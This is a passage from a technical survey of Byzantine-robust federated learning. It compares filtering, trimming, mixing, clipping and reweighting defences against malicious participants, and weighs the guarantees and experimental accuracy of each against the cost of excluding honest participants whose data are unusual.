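The proof of the distance theorem also ignores how much computation is needed. A perfect judge could find good updates by trial and error, but only very slowly. If the loss curves equally in all directions, a step of ideal length in a random direction makes on average 1/p as much progress as one along the gradient, where p is now the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need about a million random tries to match one gradient step. Participants may therefore want to collaborate for computing power even if they have nothing to learn from each other's data.

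Testing millions of candidates with a loss-based filter would also reuse the same evaluation data too often for the scores to stay reliable. So a participant that can judge a few updates from others may be unable to find equally good ones itself.

The loss theorem defines malicious updates by their effect, regardless of who sent them. An honest participant's update counts as malicious if it fails the test on 𝒟. An attacker can also add a backdoor with an update that counts as benign, as long as the average loss on 𝒟 stays low. In this respect the theorem understates the problem, since a participant could win the judging game every time and still accept the backdoor.

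### What participants with similar data can gain

In the two games, one evaluator works with its own data. Comparing participants with one another may also reveal malicious ones, even if nobody has trusted evaluation data. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can work when all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution and fewer than half of the participants are malicious.

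Their method compares datasets. It defines the distance between two datasets as the largest difference in loss that any model under consideration could have between them:

d(S_i, S_j) = max over h of |loss of h on S_i − loss of h on S_j|.

The method accepts a participant's dataset if it is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the accepted datasets together. Honest datasets come from the same distribution, so with high probability they are close to one another and the method accepts them all. A malicious dataset can be accepted only if it is close to at least one honest dataset, which limits the harm it can do. The method can be used without knowing how many participants are malicious.

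Suppose that N participants have m examples each, that k of them are honest, and that a fraction α is malicious. Let s(n) be a limit on the difference between a model's loss on n random examples and its true loss. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final model's loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most

2s(km) + 6α·s(m).

The first term is what the honest participants could achieve by pooling their data without any attackers, and the second is the cost of the attack. A participant that trains alone has a limit of 2s(m). If s(n) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it often does, dividing one limit by the other gives about 1/√k + 3α. With ten participants, the ratio is as follows:

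| Malicious participants | Guaranteed limit, relative to training alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.61 |

With one malicious participant in ten, every honest participant has a clearly better guarantee than it would have alone. With two, the improvement is slight, and with three or more, the theorem no longer guarantees a benefit. Ratios above 1 do not mean that collaboration would be harmful, because they are based on upper limits on loss, and the actual losses may be much lower.

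Adding participants reduces the first term but not the second. If a tenth of the participants are malicious, the ratio is 0.41 with 100 participants and stays above 0.3 with any number. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that, for any method, there are tasks and attacks for which the error rate exceeds α/(8m) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however many participants there are. This supports Raynal and Troncoso's claim that participants cannot eliminate the risk, but the unavoidable error can be small. For example, α/(8m) is 0.025% if a fifth of the participants are malicious and each has 100 examples.

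This result requires knowing which participant each example came from. Konstantinov and colleagues show that a method that merges all the data before trying to train robustly can fail no matter how many examples each participant has.

Their method can't be used directly in collaborative training, because it compares the datasets that participants want to keep private. They also ignore how much computation it needs, and finding the largest difference over all possible models could take a great deal. However, they note that some methods based on exchanging gradients achieve almost the same rates without pooling data. Those methods need stricter assumptions, such as a smooth or convex loss, which neural networks usually don't satisfy.

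The assumption of identical distributions is the most important limitation. An honest hospital with unusual patients would have a dataset far from most of the others, however many records it collected. The method would then exclude the hospital for the same reason it excludes an attacker.

### When the evaluator lacks a kind of case

Most of the objections to Raynal and Troncoso's argument also assume that the evaluator has a random sample of all cases, even if a small one. They therefore do not apply when the adults-only hospital from the earlier example has to judge an update about children. Checking generally takes fewer examples than learning, but the hospital has no relevant examples at all, and the amount of computation required makes no difference to that.

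One possible reply is that 𝒟 may be the wrong standard for that hospital. If it will never treat children, it can judge models only on adults. It may still learn a great deal from other hospitals if it has few patients of its own. This approach works in peer-to-peer learning, but not for a server that has to provide one model for everybody.

Another reply is that participants may know more together than any one of them does, as in systems that ask several participants to test a model. Qiao studied how much this can help. In this work, honest participants may have very different kinds of cases, but the same rule determines the right answers for all of them. The aim is to find a model with an error rate below ε for each honest participant, even though malicious participants may provide any data.

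Qiao proves that no method can guarantee this with a single shared model. Suppose ten hospitals take part, one of them malicious, and only two have records of children. The first reports that a certain test result indicates disease in children, and the second reports that it does not. The other eight have only adult records, which are consistent with both reports. The server receives the same data whether the first hospital is lying or the second is. Any shared model must be wrong about children in one of these situations, and collecting more records from every hospital would not help.

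If three hospitals had records of children and the server knew that at most one hospital was malicious, it could accept the answer that two of them agreed on. More generally, the honest participants with a particular kind of case must outnumber the malicious ones who could pretend to have it, so an honest majority among all participants is not enough.

The server can avoid the contradiction by giving each hospital its own model. Each of the two disputing hospitals then receives a model that fits its own records, so the honest hospital gets a correct model but learns nothing about children from anyone else.

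Qiao's method for producing separate models works in rounds:

1. It looks for a model that is consistent with all the data from at least nine-tenths of the remaining participants.
2. It tests this model on new examples from each remaining participant.
3. Participants for whom the model works well receive it and leave the process. The others continue to the next round.
4. Once malicious participants could make up more than a tenth of those remaining, each remaining participant learns from its own data alone.

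The second step is a kind of loss-based filter that uses each participant's data to test whether a model suits that participant. This takes relatively few examples because the model is fixed before testing begins.

Qiao compares the total number of examples with the number needed to learn from a single source. If n participants train separately, they need about n times as many. With a fraction η of malicious participants, Qiao's method needs about ηn + ln n times as many, ignoring constant factors and assuming that n is not much larger than d. For 1,000 participants, ten of them malicious, the method needs about 17 times as many, compared with 1,000 times for separate training. If everyone were honest, it would need about 7 times as many.

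The total savings are large, but participants with unusual data may not benefit. In this example, the method could leave almost 100 participants to train alone, 90 of them honest. Participants for whom the common models work badly are the most likely to be left to train alone.

Qiao also proves that an overhead of about ηn is unavoidable in the worst case. In the proof, only one honest participant has informative data, and every malicious participant imitates it using different answers. No method can tell these participants apart, so any method has to learn a separate model for each. The honest participant therefore needs as much data as it would alone. In this case, Raynal and Troncoso's conclusion holds, although their proof does not establish it in general.

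Even the total savings may be hard to obtain. Qiao's method starts by searching through groups of participants, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of participants. Finding a large group whose data agree is at least as hard as finding a large set of mutually connected points in a network, and no fast general method is known for that problem. Qiao conjectures that when the number of malicious participants grows with the total number of participants, any fast method will need almost as much data as if everyone trained separately.

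## How strict to be: the cost of excluding more

An evaluator has to set its filter's threshold, or the number of updates to drop each round, without knowing how many participants are malicious. The harm from being too strict depends largely on how much honest participants' data differ.

### What a dropped update costs

If all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, dropping some of their updates mainly slows training down. Averaging cancels much of the random noise in individual gradients, but it cancels less when there are fewer updates. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) measures this slowdown by dividing the number of steps plain averaging needs by the number another rule needs. For Krum, which keeps one update out of m participants' updates, the ratio can be as low as 1/m, so with 20 participants it might need 20 times as many steps as averaging. The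 paper describes (m − q)/m as a desirable ratio for a rule that tolerates q malicious participants. With four malicious participants out of 20, the ratio is 0.8, which means 1.25 times as many steps.

The slowdown can also be too small to notice. Xie and colleagues ran Zeno on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest participants who all had the same kind of data. Zeno dropped four updates per round and still converged as fast as plain averaging, while Krum was slightly slower.

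When participants have different data, exclusion can also change the model that training produces. Suppose an evaluator drops b of m honest updates and averages the rest. The squared distance between this average and the average of all m updates is at most b/(m − b) times the variance of the updates. This bound is 0.25 times the variance if the evaluator drops four of 20 updates, and equal to the variance if it drops ten.

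This limit holds for both loss-based and distance-based filters because it doesn't depend on how the evaluator chooses which updates to drop. The error reaches the limit when the dropped updates are identical to each other and the remaining updates are identical to each other. For example, if 16 participants send 0 and four send 1, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16. Dropping the four moves the average to 0, and the squared error of 0.04 is a quarter of the variance. A loss-based filter could drop those four if they were hospitals that treated children and the evaluation data covered only adults.

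### Zeno's guarantee when data differ

Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how far Zeno can fall short when participants have different data and the server can still sample from all of it. Of the m participants, q are malicious, and the server drops b ≥ q updates per round. V is an upper limit on the variance that randomly choosing training examples adds to an honest participant's gradient. G is an upper limit on the average squared length of an honest gradient.

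The gradient of the overall loss is zero at a minimum, so its squared length indicates how far training still has to go. Averaged over all rounds, this squared length is at most

4V/m + 4bG/m + 2b²(m − q)G/(m²(m − b)),

plus other terms that shrink towards zero as training continues. The three terms shown here stay the same however long training lasts.

With 20 participants, none of them malicious, the lasting part of the limit depends on b as follows:

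| Updates dropped per round (b) | Lasting part of the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2V |
| 1 | 0.2V + 0.21G |
| 2 | 0.2V + 0.42G |
| 3 | 0.2V + 0.65G |
| 4 | 0.2V + 0.90G |
| 5 | 0.2V + 1.17G |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing at b = 4, the setting in the test above, because the squared gradient can't exceed G anyway, and it guarantees nothing at b = 5.

Participants can reduce V by computing each gradient on more examples, but this does not reduce the terms in G, which come from leaving participants out. When everyone has the same kind of data, the lasting part of Xie and colleagues' limit is 2(b − q + 1)(m − q)V/(m − b)². This equals 0.78V when b = 4 and no participants are malicious, and participants can make it as small as they want by using more examples.

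These figures are very loose upper limits, not measured losses. Suppose nobody is malicious and participants use all their data for each gradient, so V is zero. The error from dropping b updates is then at most b/(m − b) times the variance of the updates, which is at most G minus the squared gradient. Using this bound in Xie and colleagues' argument reduces the lasting part from 0.9G to bG/m, or 0.2G for b = 4. This makes the guarantee much more useful, but it still allows training to stall before reaching a minimum.

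The test in which Zeno matched plain averaging doesn't show how much of this possible loss occurs in practice, because its participants did not differ.

### Accuracy when nobody attacks

Rules that see only the updates unavoidably lose some accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a rule can tolerate b malicious participants out of m, its worst-case squared error when everyone is honest is at least b/(m − b) times the variance of the updates. This minimum increases with the number of malicious participants the rule can tolerate.

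Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, prove a more general version with a simple example. Suppose a rule that tolerates four malicious participants receives 16 zeros and four ones. If the ones all come from malicious participants, then the honest participants all sent 0, and the rule must return exactly 0. If everyone is honest, the right answer is 0.2, but the rule must still return 0 because it receives the same 20 numbers in both cases.

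The trimmed mean achieves the lowest possible worst-case error, which is b/(m − b) times the variance when the evaluator expects b attackers among m participants. The coordinate-wise median does worse unless b is close to half of m, because it ignores all but the middle values. With 20 participants, its worst-case error is 0.82 times the variance, however many attackers the evaluator expects.

The error also limits what training can achieve. Let D be the largest variance allowed between honest participants' gradients. For some tasks, the average squared gradient never settles below bD/(m − b), however long training lasts. The loss can stay bD/(2μ(m − b)) above its minimum, where μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from the minimum. Both limits grow with D, so the same level of protection leaves a larger error when honest participants' gradients differ more.

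Yang and colleagues also trained models on CIFAR-10 without any malicious participants. Under strong skew, plain averaging reached about 89% accuracy. When they set the rules to tolerate seven malicious participants, accuracy fell to about 40% with Multi-Krum and to about 10% with the trimmed mean, which is no better than guessing.

The theorem does not apply directly to loss-based filters, because they use evaluation data as well as updates. If the evaluation data include cases like those of the four unusual participants, these participants' updates may lower the loss and the filter can keep them, as FedGreed probably did in its attack-free runs. Without such data, the filter cannot detect the value of those updates, and if it must drop four, it may make the same error as the trimmed mean.

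### Misjudging the number of malicious participants

A rule that allows for too few malicious participants may give no protection. Suppose an evaluator uses the trimmed mean with ten participants and discards only the highest and lowest values at each position. If two participants send 8,000 and the rest send 0, one of the false values survives and the result is 1,000. The attackers can make this result as large as they like. Chen and colleagues prove that training can diverge in this way even on a very simple task.

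Zeno has the same weakness. If it drops four of 20 updates but five are malicious, it keeps 16 updates when only 15 are honest, so at least one malicious update enters the average no matter how badly it scores. FedGreed and filters with a fixed threshold don't have this problem, because they can reject any number of updates.

Allowing for too many malicious participants causes a more gradual loss. If q participants are malicious and the rule tolerates b, where b is at least q, Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case squared error is at least

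b/(m − q − b)

times the variance of the honest updates. With one malicious participant among ten, this is 0.125 if the evaluator guesses correctly and 0.8 if it allows for four. A version of Krum that first averages each update with its nearest neighbours keeps the error within 84 times this minimum. So the formula correctly describes how the error grows, but the factor of 84 is too large for the upper limit to be much use in practice.

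In Chen and colleagues' proof for training, the malicious participants behave exactly like honest participants with typical data. Another b participants are honest but have data that favour a different model. The rule has to work even if these b participants are the malicious ones, so it ignores them and training converges to the majority's model. In the earlier worked example, the filter likewise kept the model at 0 instead of the honest optimum of 5/9.

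Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of misjudgement with the trimmed mean. They divided CIFAR-10 among 16 participants and set the rule to tolerate anywhere from zero to seven malicious ones. In half the tests everyone was honest, and in the others four participants sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Number tolerated (b) | None malicious, α = 0.1 | None malicious, α = 1 | Four malicious, α = 0.1 | Four malicious, α = 1 |
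|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 78.76 | 10.01 | 10.11 |
| 1 | 62.28 | 77.31 | 12.85 | 10.04 |
| 2 | 53.01 | 77.13 | 9.17 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 51.87 | 76.76 | 11.46 | 23.98 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 76.80 | 54.58 | 74.19 |
| 5 | 47.25 | 76.93 | 49.83 | 73.53 |
| 6 | 45.27 | 75.32 | 47.65 | 72.62 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 75.01 | 43.69 | 72.45 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one sharply reduced accuracy. With four attackers and strong skew, accuracy was 11.46% when the rule allowed for three and 54.58% when it allowed for four. Overestimating reduced accuracy only slightly under mild skew. But under strong skew with no attackers, allowing for two lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, and allowing for seven lowered it by 22.2.

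At b = 4 under strong skew, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none, probably because fewer honest values were discarded. The trimmed mean drops the b highest and b lowest values at each position, which here is eight of the 16. When everyone is honest, all eight come from honest participants, but when four participants send large random numbers, many of the eight are noise.

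These figures allow a rough comparison between plain averaging (b = 0) and a trimmed mean with b = 4. Suppose that either nobody is malicious or four participants send noise, and that the server wants the highest expected accuracy. It should then choose the trimmed mean only if the chance of an attack is above 28% under strong skew, or above 3% under mild skew.

A hospital might reasonably want protection against a much less likely attack, since a corrupted model could injure patients. But a model with 10% accuracy is obviously broken, and the server could discard it and start again with a stricter setting, whereas the accuracy lost by excluding honest participants might never be detected.

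Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the number of attackers as closely as possible without ever underestimating it. This is good advice against an attacker who can send any update, but it can be too cautious against a weaker one. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers malicious participants who can only mislabel their training data. It proves that plain averaging withstands this attack better than leading robust rules if participants' data differ enough. A gradient computed from wrong labels is usually no larger than an ordinary one, so it can shift an average by only a limited amount, while the error of a robust rule grows with the disagreement among honest participants.

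Plain averaging also beat Multi-Krum in Al-Masri's experiment with small, disguised malicious updates, even though Multi-Krum was given the correct number of attackers. How strict a filter should be therefore depends on what attackers can do as well as how many there are.

### Choosing a threshold

Raynal and Troncoso tested different thresholds for self-centred clipping, a distance-based rule for peer-to-peer learning. Each participant clips incoming updates to within a distance δ of its own, which limits the influence of a distant update without excluding it.

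The researchers trained models on MNIST for 50 epochs at each of three thresholds. They measured how well honest participants learned without an attack. In separate runs, they measured how far two malicious participants out of 20 could push the others towards a model whose parameters are all zero.

| Threshold (δ) | Learning without an attack | Honest participants' models under attack |
|---|---|---|
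| 0.5 | No improvement in accuracy | Moved very slowly towards the attackers' target |
| 1 | Accuracy improved but did not reach its best level | Moved part of the way |
| 5 | Accuracy improved quickly | Almost reached the target |

Raynal and Troncoso conclude that no threshold is inherently good, because the same limit applies to honest and malicious updates. They add that attackers would already have enough influence at δ = 1 to control a few of the model's parameters, for example to insert a backdoor, although the paper does not test this.

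Testing three thresholds against one attack is not enough to rule out a useful compromise. At δ = 5, the honest participants learned quickly, and the attackers needed nearly all 50 epochs to take control. Stopping training earlier might have left the participants with a good model, but the results can't confirm this because the runs that measured learning did not include the attack.

A strict loss threshold mainly holds back participants whose updates raise the evaluator's loss. It still accepts updates that clearly improve the model on the evaluation data, so participants who resemble the evaluator can continue to learn. Clipping at a small distance, by contrast, holds back everyone, whichever direction their updates point in.

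The earlier worked example shows how far a looser threshold can let an attacker move the model. The evaluator and eight honest participants have data that favour x = 0, and a ninth honest participant has data that favour x = 5. The evaluator tests each update separately, accepts it if it raises the loss by no more than a fixed amount, and averages the accepted updates. The middle column assumes that only these nine take part. The last column gives the furthest a malicious tenth participant could move the model from 0 with an update that passes the test.

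| Largest rise in loss accepted | Where the model settles without an attack | Furthest accepted malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | About 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.35 | 0.56, the honest optimum | 0.84 |

The evaluator has to accept rises in loss of almost 0.35 for the model to reach the honest optimum. The unusual participant's update would move the model from 0 to only 0.5, so the threshold that admits this participant allows an attacker to move the model further, in either direction. Averaging with the other updates reduces the effect in any one round, but the attacker can repeat the attack, and the evaluator may accept another rise in loss in the next round because it compares each update with the current model.

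### Thresholds that attackers can raise

Some methods recalculate the threshold in every round. One version of self-centred clipping sets each participant's threshold δ to the root-mean-square distance between its own update and those of its neighbours, so the threshold loosens as they disagree more. Raynal and Troncoso had malicious participants send updates designed to drive the honest participants' models apart, which almost tripled the average δ. They conclude that an attacker could then manipulate the models three times as fast.

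A loss-based filter can have the same weakness if its threshold depends on the losses of the updates it receives. Suppose eight honest models each have a loss of 1, a malicious model has a loss of 5, and the server accepts every model whose loss is below the average. The average is 1.4, so the server rejects the malicious model. If a second malicious participant sends a model with a loss of 101, the average rises to 11.4 and the server accepts the model with a loss of 5. Dividing the losses into two clusters can fail in the same way, because the extreme model may form one cluster by itself, leaving the other malicious model grouped with the honest ones.

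The median loss is 1 in both cases, so a threshold close to the median would still exclude both malicious models. Shrestha and Joshi's filter uses a median in its accuracy test, which makes the test harder to manipulate as long as most updates are honest. But a median reflects typical participants, so an honest update trained on unusual data can still fail.

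## Limiting influence instead of excluding participants

A filter can give one participant full influence and another none because of a small difference in their scores. Other defences include all or most participants and limit how far any of them can move the model. An honest hospital with unusual patients might then contribute something in every round. But these methods also have to work without knowing who is malicious, which limits what they can guarantee.

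### The error that no method can avoid

The usual measure of heterogeneity is the variance of honest participants' gradients. The simplest condition requires this variance to stay below a constant G², whatever the model's parameters. (In Zeno's guarantee, G limited the length of gradients; here it limits their disagreement.)

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this requirement can fail even when participants are only fitting a straight line. Suppose the model is a number x, one participant's gradient is x and another's is always 0. The average gradient is x/2 and the mean squared distance from it is x²/4, which has no upper limit. They therefore use a looser condition:

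mean of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖²,

where g_i is participant i's gradient and ḡ is the honest average. The example satisfies it with G = 0 and B = 1. At the minimum of the average honest loss ḡ is zero, so G limits the disagreement that remains there. B allows for extra disagreement further away, and may have to be large if some participants' losses curve much more sharply than the average loss.

Suppose that f of n participants are malicious. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average honest loss closer to its minimum than

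(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²,

where μ again measures how steeply the loss rises away from the minimum. If the malicious share is 1/(2 + B²) or more, no method can guarantee anything. With two malicious participants out of ten, the middle factor is as follows:

| B² | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 or more | No guarantee possible |

The earlier example, with eight honest participants whose data favour x = 0 and a ninth whose data favour x = 5, shows where the limit comes from. Here G² is 2.47 and B is zero, so with one malicious participant the formula gives a minimum error of 0.039. The true minimum is higher. If the malicious participant behaves exactly like an honest one whose data favour x = −5, the server can't tell which of the two unusual participants is lying, so the honest optimum could be 5/9 or −5/9. A model at 0 has an excess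 loss of 0.154 in both cases, and any other model has a higher loss in one of them.

A filter that drops both unusual participants also leaves the model at 0. So limiting their influence instead can't guarantee a better result against this attacker, at least if everyone has to share one model. It can do better only if the attacker is less well disguised or the server has information that distinguishes the two participants.

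Exclusion can also do much worse than the limit. Suppose two honest participants send −1, six send 0, and two malicious ones send slightly less than 1. The honest average is −0.25. If Multi-Krum is set to drop two updates, it drops the honest pair because the malicious pair are slightly closer to the rest, and it returns about 0.25. Shortening all four nonzero updates to the same small length would return about 0, with a quarter of Multi-Krum's squared error. Bareilles and colleagues use this construction to prove that Multi-Krum's worst-case error ratio is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when fewer than a third of participants are malicious. This bound is four times the lowest worst-case ratio any rule can achieve.

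### Mixing updates before combining them

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed a simple way to make honest updates more alike. The server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group, and applies a robust rule such as the median to the averages. Differences between honest updates partly cancel within a group, so with many participants the variance falls by a factor of about s.

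In the earlier example, 16 honest participants send 0 and four send 1, so the average is 0.2 but the median is 0. If the server makes four groups of five, most groups contain one or two of the unusual updates. The median of the group averages equals the overall average of 0.2 in 87% of random groupings.

But one malicious update can corrupt its whole group. Two malicious participants in different groups would control two of the four averages, enough to move the median as far as they liked, whereas the median of 20 separate updates can withstand nine malicious ones. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), by several of the researchers behind the error limit above, points out that bucketing can multiply the malicious share by s. Bucketing also gives no guarantee for any particular round, since chance may put all the similar updates in one group, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

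*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. This procedure is deterministic. According to Allouah and colleagues, mixing first brings several rules within a constant factor of the best possible error ratio, f/(n − 2f). It particularly helps the median, which has a large worst-case error on its own.

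Mixing brings unusual participants closer to the others by diluting what they send. In the example with 16 zeros and four ones, suppose the server allows for four malicious participants. Each update of 0 has 16 nearest neighbours, counting itself, that are all zeros, so it stays at 0. Each update of 1 becomes the average of four ones and 12 zeros, or 0.25. The updates now differ by much less, but the four unusual participants have lost three-quarters of their distinctive contribution before the server applies the robust rule.

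In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that both bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing fail as conditions get harder. They divided MNIST among 20 participants, sorting a fraction ρ of the images by digit before handing them out and spreading the rest evenly. At ρ = 0.5, rules combined with bucketing failed with more than four malicious participants, although the same rules could withstand at least six without it. With six malicious participants, nearest-neighbour mixing helped several rules up to ρ = 0.6, but they failed above 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain that when honest updates lie far apart, their nearest neighbours are more likely to include malicious ones.

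Allouah and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which each of ten honest participants had images of only one digit. One to nine malicious participants sent reversed gradients. The researchers combined nearest-neighbour mixing with four rules, and all four failed once more than a quarter of participants were malicious. Earlier theory, which did not include B, put the limit at one half.

### Reweighting examples so that honest updates agree

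The weighted loss of Erbani and colleagues makes participants send more similar updates, whereas bucketing and mixing work on updates that already differ. Before training, the server announces a target mix of classes, in which class c has share q_c. Each participant multiplies its loss on every example of class c by q_c/p_c, where p_c is that class's share of the participant's data. If the target is an even mix of three classes and a participant's data are one-sixth dogs, one-sixth flowers and two-thirds frogs, the weights are 2 for dogs and flowers and ½ for frogs.

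An honest gradient is approximately Σ p_c μ_c, where μ_c is the average gradient for class c. The weights turn this into Σ q_c μ_c, which is the same for everyone. This reduces G, so it lowers the error limit instead of only bringing a rule closer to it. If the target matches the overall mix of honest participants' data, training still aims for the same model as it would without the weights.

The method works only as well as that approximation holds. Reweighting can't correct for hospitals whose scanners make the same disease look different. It also works badly when examples are scarce. If a participant has only one image of a class among 1,000, and the target share is a tenth, that image gets a weight of 100. A participant with no examples of a class can't supply that class's part of the gradient. With ten classes and an even target, a participant with only one class sends 0.1μ_c, which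 is a tenth of what they would send under ordinary training and still points in an unusual direction.

Erbani and colleagues tested the method with 17 participants under strong skew (α = 0.3). The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy (%), averaged over the course of training and across four robust rules and five attacks.

| Method | 2 malicious | 4 malicious | 6 malicious | 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
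| Robust rule alone | 51.9 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| With bucketing | 52.8 | 37.5 | 24.5 | 12.0 |
| With nearest-neighbour mixing | 62.7 | 48.7 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| With weighted loss | 62.5 | 54.0 | 38.9 | 20.3 |
| With weighted loss and mixing | 65.4 | 60.1 | 49.0 | 34.2 |
| The same, with false class reports | 65.0 | 58.2 | 42.7 | 21.3 |

Bucketing made no difference with six or eight malicious participants because the recommended group size, n/(2f) rounded down, was then 1. Adding the weighted loss to mixing helped most when there were many attackers. On MNIST, it raised accuracy under the worst attack from 49.6% to 78.9% with six malicious participants, but only from 18.1% to 24.1% with eight.

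The weighted loss did worse on Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. With two malicious participants, mixing alone reached 69.6%, compared with 64.0% for mixing and the weighted loss together. One likely reason is that, with so many classes, most participants had few or no examples of some, which made the reweighted gradients noisy or incomplete.

If the server calculates the target mix from the class shares that participants report, malicious participants can also distort it by claiming to have only the rarest class. With eight malicious participants, this lie cancelled the benefit of the weighted loss and left accuracy slightly below that of mixing alone (last row of the table). Because the server sets the target only once, a successful lie affects every later round. A target based on reliable outside statistics, such as national disease rates, would avoid the problem.

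The weighted loss could in principle help loss-based filters too, because an update that reflects every class is less likely to raise the loss on a mixed evaluation set than one that reflects a single class. Erbani and colleagues tested the weighted loss only with rules based on the distance or position of updates.

### Learning how much weight to give each participant

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat each participant's weight in the average as something to learn along with the model. They choose the parameters θ and the weights w_i to minimise

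Σ w_i f_i(θ),

where f_i is participant i's loss on its own data. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap t, and at most s may be above zero. In each round:

1. Participants send their gradients, and the server makes a trial model using the current weights.
2. Participants report their loss and gradient at the trial model.
3. The server gives each participant the score w_i + βγ⟨g_i, ḡ′⟩ − βℓ_i. Here g_i is the participant's original gradient, ḡ′ is the weighted average of the new gradients, ℓ_i is the reported loss, γ is the learning rate and β controls how fast the weights change.
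4. It keeps the s highest scores, sets the other weights to zero, and adjusts the remaining weights to satisfy the cap and add up to 1.
5. It updates the model with the new weights.

Although the method uses adjustable weights, the settings Parsa and colleagues chose reduce it to ordinary exclusion. To exclude b participants, they set s = n − b and t = 1/(n − b). The only weights that satisfy these limits are zero for b participants and equal for everyone else. A higher cap t allows unequal weights, but also lets a malicious participant have more influence.

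The score also penalises high losses, which honest participants with unusual data tend to have. If only the nine honest participants in the worked example take part but the server still allows for one attacker, the server can reduce the objective to zero by dropping the participant at 5 and setting x to 0. If it kept that participant and dropped a typical one, the objective could not fall below 1.37. Parsa and colleagues report that honest participants' losses stayed close together even under strong skew, so this penalty may have mattered little in their tests. It could matter more for hospitals whose patients are harder to predict.

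Those tests used 200 participants. In the most skewed version, 90% of each digit's images in MNIST went to one group of participants. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 80 malicious participants. The Bulyan rule uses Krum to select updates and a median to refine the result. "Disguised" updates are built from the statistics of honest gradients.

| Attack | Plain average | Clipping | Bulyan | Learned weights |
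|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradients | 10.0 | 10.0 | 83.8 | 87.4 |
| Backdoor | 79.7 | 81.5 | 33.9 | 87.9 |
| Two attacks combined | 68.3 | 10.0 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Disguised | 84.2 | 81.6 | 21.2 | 70.1 |

Learned weights gave the best results against the first three attacks, although ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether the backdoor worked. Against the disguised attack, they did 14 points worse than no defence.

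That last result is a problem for the paper's argument about clever attackers. Parsa and colleagues reason that a malicious participant can gain weight for a few rounds by reporting a slightly low loss, but that its gradient will eventually expose it if it points in a harmful direction. If the gradient points in the same direction as the honest ones, they argue, it can't do much damage. This may be true of one attacker, whose weight the cap keeps small, but a group can gain much more weight. Under the settings above, the server would keep 120 of the 200 participants and weight them equally. If all 80 malicious participants looked typical enough to be kept, they would hold two-thirds of the total weight, compared with 40% in a plain average. The accuracy figures don't show whether this happened.

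### Clipping and the truncated-quadratic rule

Centred clipping limits how much each participant can change the result. The server starts from an estimate v and shortens every difference x_i − v that is longer than a radius τ to length τ. It then moves v by the average of all the differences and repeats. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a rule based on the Huber loss, which penalises small distances by their square and large ones in proportion to their length.

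They also show that outliers bias both rules. Suppose eight honest participants send 0, two malicious ones send 100, and τ is 1. The result settles at 0.25, where the honest participants' combined pull of 8 × 0.25 balances the malicious pull of 2 × 1. Sending 1,000 instead of 100 would not increase this bias, but the bias can add up over many rounds. It disappears only if the outliers' pulls cancel out, which colluding attackers can easily prevent.

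The truncated-quadratic rule removes this bias by giving an update full weight inside the radius and none outside it. In the example, it returns 0. But it also excludes honest outliers, so it amounts to a distance-based filter applied anew each round.

In the one-number training example with nine honest participants, clipping with a radius of 1 lets the participant at 5 pull the model to 0.125, compared with the honest optimum of 0.56. A malicious tenth participant could move the model anywhere between 0 and 0.25. Clipping with a radius of 4.5 would let the model reach the honest optimum, but the attacker could then move it anywhere between 0 and 1.06. The truncated-quadratic rule with a radius of 1, by contrast, gives no weight to the participant at 5 once the model is close to 0, so the model settles at 0. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can still move it by 0.125 in either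 direction, as far as under clipping with the same radius.

The choice of radius therefore decides who counts. Wang and colleagues' theory sets it with

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ)(D² + V),

where δ is the malicious share, D is the distance from the current estimate to the honest average, and V is the variance of honest updates. In the example with one attacker in ten, an estimate at the honest average gives a radius of 4.7. The unusual participant's update is 4.4 away, so the rule would include it. But the server doesn't know the honest average or variance, and estimates them from medians. Eight of the ten participants send the same gradient, so the estimated variance is zero and the rule drops the unusual one. Real gradients are never identical, but medians favour typical participants here too.

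Wang and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST with six malicious participants out of 20 and strong skew (ρ = 0.7). Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Attack | Huber rule | Truncated-quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Wrong labels | 91.2 | 96.5 |
| Bit-flipping | 9.8 | 93.8 |
| Enlarged inner-product attack | 82.3 | 95.8 |
| Small disguised changes | 94.0 | 92.1 |
| Copying an honest participant | 95.7 | 92.6 |

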